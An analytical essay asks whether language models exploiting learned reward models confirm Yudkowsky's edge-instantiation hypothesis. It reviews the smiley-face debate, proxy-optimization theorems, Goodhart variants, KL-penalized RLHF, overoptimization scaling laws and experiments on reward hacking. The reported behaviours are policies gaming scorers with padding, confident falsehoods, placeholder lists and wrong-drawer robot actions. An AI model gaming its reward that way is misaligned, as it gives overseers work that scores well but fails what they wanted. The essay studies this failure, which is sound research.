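# Do exploits of learned reward models count as edge instantiation?

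## What edge instantiation claims, and how to test for it

Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that, for almost any goal people might write down or teach to a machine, the outcome that scores highest tends to be a strange extreme they never had in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem when the examples were thought experiments about machines far more capable than any that existed. Since then, developers have begun to train language models to get high scores from other neural networks, and researchers have recorded how this goes wrong. The models write longer answers, add more stock hedges and state falsehoods confidently, and certain strings of nonsense receive high scores. Do these exploits confirm the hypothesis, or do they only resemble what it describes?

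A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A reward model is a neural network that gives each response a numerical score, trained on comparisons that people or AI systems made between responses. The policy is the language model that writes the responses, and training (or a filter that keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts) raises its scores. The reward model plays roughly the role of the utility function in the older arguments, though a trained policy may not maximize anything.

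### A maximum at the edge

In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky describes someone who has an outcome X in mind and gives an agent a scoring function F that seems like it should rate X highly. The agent looks for the maximum of F, which turns out to be a very unnatural instance of X, or not X at all. Yudkowsky applies this claim to "most utility functions we might try to formalize or teach". "Teach" includes goals that a machine learns from examples, and a reward model is one of these.

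Yudkowsky claims that a search for the highest score tends systematically towards the edges of the solution space, so we should expect extreme solutions. A vague instruction alone would not produce this tendency, because many outcomes fit such an instruction, and an agent that picked among them at random would often choose an ordinary one.

The entry borrows an illustration from the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone who has four buckets of water in mind tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron. If the agent's utility function rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, the agent prefers 4,000 buckets to four and floods the workplace. If the designer anticipates this and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the agent stays within the limit by building a small helper, which builds others, and together they still flood the workplace.

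This second flood follows a wider pattern, the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a decision criterion that ranks X highest and a designer who adds a penalty P meant to exclude everything inside X. The next-best option may then be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. The article gives three conditions for this to keep happening: the agent must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X, and the designers must lack a complete definition of what they value there. Noughts and crosses is not rich enough, because no other square works almost like the centre. But if designers forbid heroin as a means of making people happy, some other chemical will do nearly the same job. Experimenters can now look for the pattern in reward models by penalizing one exploit and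 watching what replaces it.

An agent with a capped goal can still choose an extreme plan if it is unsure of the result. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. Its expected utility is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, where p is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. If adding four buckets and shutting down gives p = 0.999, while using a crowd of helpers to keep refilling the cauldron gives p = 0.9999, an agent that maximizes expected utility will use the crowd.

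A further change is to have the agent accept any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.999. Flooding the room still passes, so some other stage of the agent's reasoning has to choose between the flood and the four buckets. If that stage ranks plans by a score of its own (Yudkowsky imagines one that tries to save disk space), the agent can again end up with an extreme plan. This step of the argument is weaker than the earlier ones because it shows only that the threshold permits the flood, not that the flood is likely. An agent that took the first acceptable plan from a source of mostly ordinary plans would usually fetch four buckets.

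The argument assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal. A capable agent will therefore not act on what its makers meant unless they built it to care about that. The argument also assumes that human values are complicated. If they were simple, someone could write them out in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be the best one.

Yudkowsky adds a claim about timing that makes the hypothesis hard to test. When an agent has few options, the best one may also be the ordinary one, so the agent seems to work as intended. Extreme options become available when the agent acquires new means or searches a wider range of plans, which the entry calls the context change problem. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be much less severe in weak systems, and expects patches that seem to fix weak systems to fail in strong ones. The hypothesis is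 therefore consistent with either few or many serious exploits today. Exploits that stay equally mild, or fade, as the search grows stronger would be evidence against it.

### The smile recognizer

The first example in Yudkowsky's entry goes back to *Super-intelligent Machines*, a 2001 magazine column by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could not restrain an intelligent machine, which would look for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted machines to have emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Hibbard saw some of the danger, and warned against reducing the machine's values to one number such as average human happiness,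 since this might reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that an AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a utility function that could be satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In a draft chapter circulated two years later, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The chapter linked this to a story about an army neural network that had supposedly learned to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It had supposedly learned the weather instead, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. Yudkowsky has since admitted never finding an original source for the story.

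In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that the plan had nothing to do with the army's network. He wrote that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation, and that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognizers of human expressions would be more accurate than people and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard's longer answer, adds that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky had confused it with one kind of neural network.

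Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied the next day that the problem applied to supervised learning in general. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same tank photographs, would have made the same mistake. An AI also can't review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because the AI is the code. While the AI is still weak, it can't tile a galaxy with anything, so its training never includes a molecular smiley face labeled "not a smile". Once it can, human frowns count for little against the huge number of tiny smiles.

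Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* illustrates this with two small collections of pictures. In the first, three smiles are labeled plus, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labeled minus. The second has no labels and includes two molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts these as smiles and a rule that groups them with the cats and boats can both fit every label in the first collection. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 raised to that number of ways to divide them into smiles and everything else, so a few labels leave a vast number of rules possible. Which of these a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend examples in one direction rather than another.

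Much of the disagreement is about what accuracy means. Hibbard's recognizer would be better than people at classifying the faces and voices it is likely to encounter. But an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest, so it needs only one kind of mistake that is easy to produce, even if that mistake is rare among ordinary photographs. The second argument seems to me the stronger one, as far as it goes.

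However, although the labels allow a recognizer to count molecular faces as smiles, that doesn't mean it would. We would need an experiment to find out how a given network extends its examples to new cases, and neither side had one.

*Magical Categories* also grants Hibbard a perfect recognizer, one that accepts only the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles, and all of them. The machine then wires human faces into permanent smiles and copies them. So the plan can fail in two ways. The recognizer may misidentify smiles, or a smile may be a poor sign of happiness. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a fault of the second kind, that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, and now called it moot.

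From the beginning, the example had a learned recognizer and an optimizer trying to score well on it, which is roughly the relationship between a reward model and a policy. The version in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) makes this explicit. People show a value-learning algorithm examples of happy, smiling humans, and the AI starts making people smile. The method looks sound until the AI is clever enough to make molecular smiley faces, and then it makes those instead.

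### Why neglected variables run to extremes

Yudkowsky credits the explanation for why the faces would be tiny to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. When an optimizer works on a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those remaining variables, the solution may be very bad.

If M is the mass of available material and m is the mass of one smile, the number of smiles is N = M/m. With 5,000 tonnes of matter and 5 kilograms per smiling head, N is one million. With 5-gram figurines, it is one billion. At 5 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms, the mass of a cluster of a few million atoms, N reaches 10²⁶. The goal doesn't mention size, but N rises whenever m falls, so the maximum is at the smallest object that the recognizer still accepts. Size goes to an extreme because smaller smiles leave matter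 for more of them. Optimization would not push a variable to an extreme if it had no such effect on the score, which is why Russell's claim needs the word "often".

The calculation also shows what Hibbard's objection could achieve. A better recognizer raises the smallest acceptable m, perhaps all the way to that of a living human face, but the optimizer still selects the object with the smallest m that the recognizer accepts.

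*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this reasoning into theorems. In its model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a human's utility rises strictly with each one. A constraint function that also rises with each attribute limits which states are feasible, so the human cannot have more of everything. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. The human gives a robot a proxy utility function that covers only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy until the proxy's value reaches its attainable maximum or grows without limit.

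Their first theorem is that if this process reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state was not final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state need not be bad. Whether it is bad depends largely on how low the minimums are.

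Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designer's best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. If the site began with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6.5 each of diversity and well-being, its total was 15, so complete optimization leaves it worse off than no optimization, even though the first steps helped.

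The second theorem gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy can lose an unlimited amount of utility. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy drives utility to u or below if the minimum possible value of a missing attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed. Diminishing returns help to secure the guarantee, because each extra unit of revenue is then worth less, while the well-being given up for it is not worth less.

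The theorems support Russell's remark under stated conditions, but they leave open whether language models meet those conditions. The proxy in the theorems does not depend on the missing attributes, whereas a reward model takes the whole response as input, and almost anything in it may slightly affect the score. The theorems also assume that the robot optimizes to the end, whereas developers stop training at some point and usually penalize the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Finally, the theorems require the attributes to compete for something scarce. Molecular faces and human heads compete for matter, but it is less clear what accuracy and politeness compete for in a paragraph of text.

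Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when patching can work, which Yudkowsky's cauldron example does not. They let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might ruin an attribute missing from the proxy for a negligible proxy gain, and the safest course is to switch it off at once. But if the robot reduces missing attributes only as much as its proxy gains require, and moves slowly compared with the updates, a human who always names the attributes that currently matter most can secure steady improvement until those attributes no longer matter more than the next most important one. Repeated correction works here because the human knows what matters at each step, whereas the designer who wrote the 50-kilogram rule knew only which disaster to forbid.

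### Goodhart's law and its variants

Edge instantiation is related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and only one of them, the extremal variant, is close to edge instantiation.

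Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If a measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, then selecting for high M also selects for high error. Suppose the goal and error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. A response that measures 4 then has an expected true value of 2, and one that measures 6 has an expected true value of 3. The measure overstates the value of high-scoring responses, but a higher score still predicts a higher true value, and nothing strange appears. This can change when the error has a fatter tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Noise alone can therefore make hard selection harmful, without any systematic pull towards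 a particular odd feature.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough where people collected their data, just as a curve fitted to a narrow range can be badly wrong outside it. Or the world itself may work differently there, as when the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the layer of air nearest the ground. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and says the danger lies in optimizing so hard that one leaves the realm of the typical. Molecular smiley faces fit this description well, since no photograph in the training set resembles them. Edge instantiation adds that the result looks wrong to the people who set the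 goal, and that forbidding it leads to another like it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. This padding might stop at a modest length, in which case it would be an example of Goodhart's law but not of edge instantiation, because the answers would not be extreme.

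Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. According to the same paper, it was unlikely in the models of 2022, which were too weak to manipulate their scorers on purpose. Edge instantiation doesn't require such intent. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because Manheim and Garrabrant classify as adversarial a case in which a regulator ties an agent's incentives to a measure, and the agent's own selection pressure then causes extremal effects. Training a policy against a reward model fits this description fairly well.

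### Five marks

Yudkowsky gives no test for recognizing edge instantiation in a working system. The five marks below are reconstructed from his text and its examples, and another reader might define them differently.

1. **An extreme value.** Some feature of the high-scoring response lies at or near the limit of what the system can produce. The definition places the maximum at an edge of the solution space, as with the size of the smiles.
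2. **An unnatural result.** The people who set the goal would call the response a poor instance of what they wanted, or no instance. A very long answer that deserved its length would not count.
3. **Selection by score as the cause.** The response wins because it scores highly. A habit that the language model picked up from its original training text, and that reward training left alone, fails here, and so does an accident of ambiguous wording.
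4. **A new extreme when someone forbids the old one.** This is the flood that follows the 50-kilogram rule. An exploit that one patch cures for good lacks it.
5. **Worsening with stronger search.** More optimization, or a wider range of options, should make the result more extreme or less like what people wanted. This comes from the context change problem.

Ordinary defects can show the first three marks. If a badly calibrated scorer overrates one odd phrase, optimizing against it will produce that phrase in bulk, and an engineer may fix the scorer quickly. Recurrence after a patch and worsening under optimization pressure distinguish Yudkowsky's hypothesis from a list of bugs. They also take the most work to check, because each requires a series of training runs or searches rather than a look at one bad answer.

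What counts as unnatural depends on who is judging. Hibbard's engineers would see at once that a molecular picture was not a smile. But the people who compare responses for a reward model may like the very feature that earns the undeserved score, and then the designers, or an expert with time to check the facts, have to judge instead. Even a case that clearly showed all five marks would not settle Yudkowsky's larger forecast of disaster. It would show that the mechanism occurs in a language model, but the forecast also depends on how capable later agents become and on whether anyone finds a goal, or a limit on search, that keeps working.

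## How a reward model is trained, and how far optimization pushes against it

To look for the five marks in a language model, we need to know where the score comes from and how hard training pushes to raise it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a procedure that much later work has followed. They wanted a language model to summarize Reddit posts. Nobody had a formula for a good summary, but people could read two summaries and choose the better one.

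### From comparisons to a score

The team started with a language model trained to imitate summaries by Reddit users. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including this model and the users, and paid labelers to pick the better of two. They published 64,832 of these comparisons.

The reward model began as a copy of the summarizing model. The team added a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into ratings, connects this number to the labelers' choices. If two summaries have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a labeler prefers the first is

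P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two summaries have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The training loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability the model gave the labeler's choice. If the chosen summary had a lead of 2, the loss is 0.13. If the rejected summary had that lead, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the network more.

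The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the users' own summaries had an average score of zero. The loss also covers only the pairs that labelers compared, so the network extrapolates a score for any response unlike these, with no training example to constrain it.

### The rater gap and the model gap

The reward model's score can differ from what developers want in two ways. The rater gap is the difference between what developers want and what raters approve. The model gap is the difference between what raters approve and what the reward model predicts they approve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward. This is the sum of the rater gap and the model gap.

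OpenAI had encountered the rater gap in an earlier project, where labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Any remaining rater gap was too small to distinguish from the researchers' own disagreements, at least for short summaries of posts that a labeler could read in full.

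The model gap also looked small. When labelers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But these are averages over text that a person or an ordinary language model might write. As with Hibbard's smile recognizer, accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't guarantee accuracy on whatever an optimizer finds.

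More comparisons can narrow the model gap but not the rater gap, and a reward model that predicts raters better also reproduces their mistakes better. If an AI judge replaces the human raters, the target becomes one model's approximation of human values, with that model's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues point out. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, leave less room for opinion but usually don't check how the policy reached its answer.

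### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Once the reward model is trained, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score when the policy moved away from the reference policy, which was the summarizing model before reinforcement learning. They said the penalty encourages the policy to keep its responses varied and discourages responses too different from those the reward model was trained on.

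The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each response y, take the log of the ratio between its new probability π(y) and its reference probability π_ref(y), then average this over the responses that the new policy writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives one particular answer, which the reference policy would have given once in a thousand tries, is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats away. Training then maximizes

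average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of each nat. In one set of runs with the same reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 moved the policy from 3.8 nats away to 19.

This objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the second term depends on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

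Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. Ordinary answers have a reference probability of about 0.99 and a reward of 1, padded answers have a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 3, and a kind of nonsense has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a reward of 20. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.99 × e ≈ 2.69, 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20 and 10⁻⁹ × e²⁰ ≈ 0.49. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the shares in the third row.

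| β | Ordinary | Padded | Nonsense | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 99% | 1% | one in a billion | 0 nats |
| 2 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.001% | 0.01 nats |
| 1 | 79.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% | 2.6 nats |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 20.7 nats |

The nonsense always had the highest reward, but at β = 2 a user would see it only about once in 76,000 responses. As β falls, its share grows abruptly, from 0.7% at β = 1.2 to 95% at β = 0.8. It overtakes ordinary answers when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the natural log of how many times rarer it was to begin with. Here the advantage is 19 and the nonsense was 990 million times rarer, which has a log of 20.7, so the crossover is at β = 19/20.7, or about 0.92. A developer who tested only β = 2 would see slightly more padding and no sign that nonsense would take over at lower β.

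Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the nonsense's lead of 19 means that raters would choose the ordinary answer over it about once in 180 million comparisons. No group of raters behaves like that, so the error lies in the model gap. The padded answer's lead of 2 means that 88% of raters should prefer it. If they do, the reward model has predicted their preferences correctly, and the error lies in the rater gap.

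The formula describes the best policy under the objective, but training may not find it. Reinforcement learning reinforces responses that the policy has written, and a run that samples a few million responses would probably never produce one with a probability of one in a billion. Training might still reach such a response gradually if slightly nonsensical responses scored a little higher than normal ones. An extreme can therefore stay out of reach either because β is high or because there are no higher-scoring intermediate responses leading to it.

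### Best-of-n

Developers can also apply a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64. It grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at 1,000 responses and 10 at 60,000.

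Best-of-n can make any response at most n times more probable, because it can only return one of its n drafts. In the example above, best-of-64 would return a padded answer about 47% of the time and nonsense about six times in 100 million. The KL-penalized optimum has no such limit, and at β = 1 it made nonsense more than 140 million times more probable. Best-of-n would need about 155 million drafts to return nonsense as often.

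### Where the true reward peaks

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing optimization by training several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different β. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the users' summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The policy that had moved furthest, about 250 nats, wrote odd summaries.

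The reward model still withstood more optimization than ROUGE, an older, hand-designed metric that scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When the team selected the best of up to 2,048 summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected by reward model. So more search can be useful with a learned score than with a crude explicit one, though both eventually fail.

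Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at scoring highly, but the score no longer reflects what people want.

Measuring the whole curve with human labelers would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which the policy was not trained on.

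The gold score rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients a and b are called α and β in the paper, whose β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly it erodes. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

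With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size mattered much less. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If strength of search means policy size, these results don't support Yudkowsky's forecast that exploits worsen with capability, though they cover only two policy sizes.

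Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL divergence. The measurements support the first view, though Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to training settings.

They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, the variant closest to edge instantiation. But a falling average doesn't show what the responses the proxy picks look like. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten drafts according to a small proxy was a sponge, which is the right answer. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, and had a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and had the highest proxy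 score of all and a gold score slightly above the sponge's. The tornado and the pothole are odd answers, but they are ordinary English sentences, and nothing about them is at the limit of what the policy can write.

The experiment measures only the model gap. The gold model's labels define what is good, so the experiment cannot detect cases where raters approve of something they shouldn't. The paper acknowledges this and mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Because the gold and proxy models were similar networks, some strange responses may have scored too high on both, which would make the measured fall too small.

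The curve also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a policy directly on the comparisons, using a loss that treats the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

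*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much reward a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons. In its model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K nats from the reference and M comparisons has an average gain of at most σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term arises because moving K nats is roughly like choosing the best of e^K drafts, and the best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. The number of comparisons needed to make use of a larger KL budget therefore grows exponentially with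 the budget.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak closely followed √log M, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results establish that the benefit of data grows very slowly but are weaker evidence for the exact form. Over this 500-fold increase in M, √log M rises by only about 40%.

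Their theory also shows that scarce data doesn't necessarily make the true reward fall. The proxy in their proofs scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an unfamiliar response gets an average score. Optimizing such a proxy can stop raising the true reward, but it can't lower it on average. The fall that OpenAI measured therefore requires a proxy that gives high scores to responses without good evidence about them. For a learned goal, edge instantiation requires the same defect, unless the error comes from the raters.

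### Why the tail of the error matters

In the worked example, one response had a very high score and a very low probability, and the KL penalty kept it rare until β fell to about 1. Whether a penalty can do this in general depends on how quickly high scores become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and compares heavy-tailed errors with light-tailed ones. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

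Suppose a policy raises its average proxy reward by 10 by occasionally producing a response that scores 1,000,000. It needs to do so once in 100,000 responses. If the reference policy has a heavy tail, exceeding a score of t with probability 1/t², it already produces such a response once in a trillion tries. Raising that rate to once in 100,000 adds about 0.00001 × log(10⁷), or 0.00016 nats, of KL divergence from the reference policy. If the probability is instead e^−t, the same change adds about 10 nats. Under the heavy tail, the policy can get the same average gain from even higher scores produced less often, and the divergence then shrinks towards zero, so no positive penalty per nat is enough to prevent this.

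Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. These policies earn no more true reward than the reference policy. They behave normally almost all the time, but very rarely produce an output with an enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The rare outputs closely resemble edge instantiation, but a developer who read a few thousand outputs would probably miss them.

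If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. The same contrast appears if the developer keeps only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. The remaining responses mostly have large errors if the error is heavy-tailed, but include better and better responses if it is sufficiently light-tailed.

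The researchers then examined real reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal, which means a light tail. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only about 2 to 3 points above a typical response, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. By the crossover rule from the worked example, this sequence would overtake normal responses only if β fell to about 0.002. The real threshold could be somewhat higher, because a family of similar sequences would together be more probable than any one of them.

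This evidence makes catastrophic Goodhart from heavy-tailed errors look unlikely for those models, but it doesn't explain why true reward falls in practice. If the errors were independent and light-tailed, true reward should keep rising. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, which is the more likely explanation. A reward model may overrate the responses that are worse. For example, it might reward confidence, and the policy might become more confident by dropping accurate qualifications. A bounded reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but not a slower decline.

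### Which failures grow

The formula for the best policy can also predict which failures will become more common. When β is large, a kind of response becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the policy's overall average. In the worked example the overall average is 1.02 and padding scores above it, so padding becomes more frequent. This can happen even if padding scores no higher than good answers, because it can replace bad ones.

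Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested this on robots, whose reward models score camera images of an attempt. A robot had to open the middle drawer. Before reward training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Most other attempts achieved little. Robometer, the reward model, gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Training against Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

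The usual checks would have missed the problem, because Robometer separated successes from failures well overall (most failures were easy to recognize) and the success rate rose during training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, but the policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks competed directly with correct ones. The researchers predicted in advance which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

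With stronger optimization, the formula predicts something different, because the highest scores matter more than averages. If failures get the very highest scores, they eventually displace successes, as happened in some of the drawer experiments. The formula only approximates a full training run, since training can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Selection by score makes a robot open the neighbouring drawer more often, but doing so is an ordinary mistake rather than an extreme act.

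Recent language models trained against AI judges also show the inverted U. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a list of criteria for each prompt and rewarded each response by the weighted share it satisfied. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical questions. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger model from another company graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The reward was capped at 100%, so the decline did not depend on a heavy tail.

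The stronger judge can make mistakes too, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other score rose. Policy size again had no clear effect. On the science questions, the average score late in training was below its peak by 17 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 22 for a 4-billion one and 16 for a 1.7-billion one. Almost all of these results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

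Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by hiding a random part of each list of criteria at every training step, so that no single shortcut earned a reward every time. With about half the criteria hidden, the score on science questions late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4%, and the peak score hardly changed. Hiding similar criteria together worked even better, because a shortcut could otherwise still earn a reward through a near-copy of a hidden criterion. Without these measures, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions reached the maximum allowed length.

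## Length inflation

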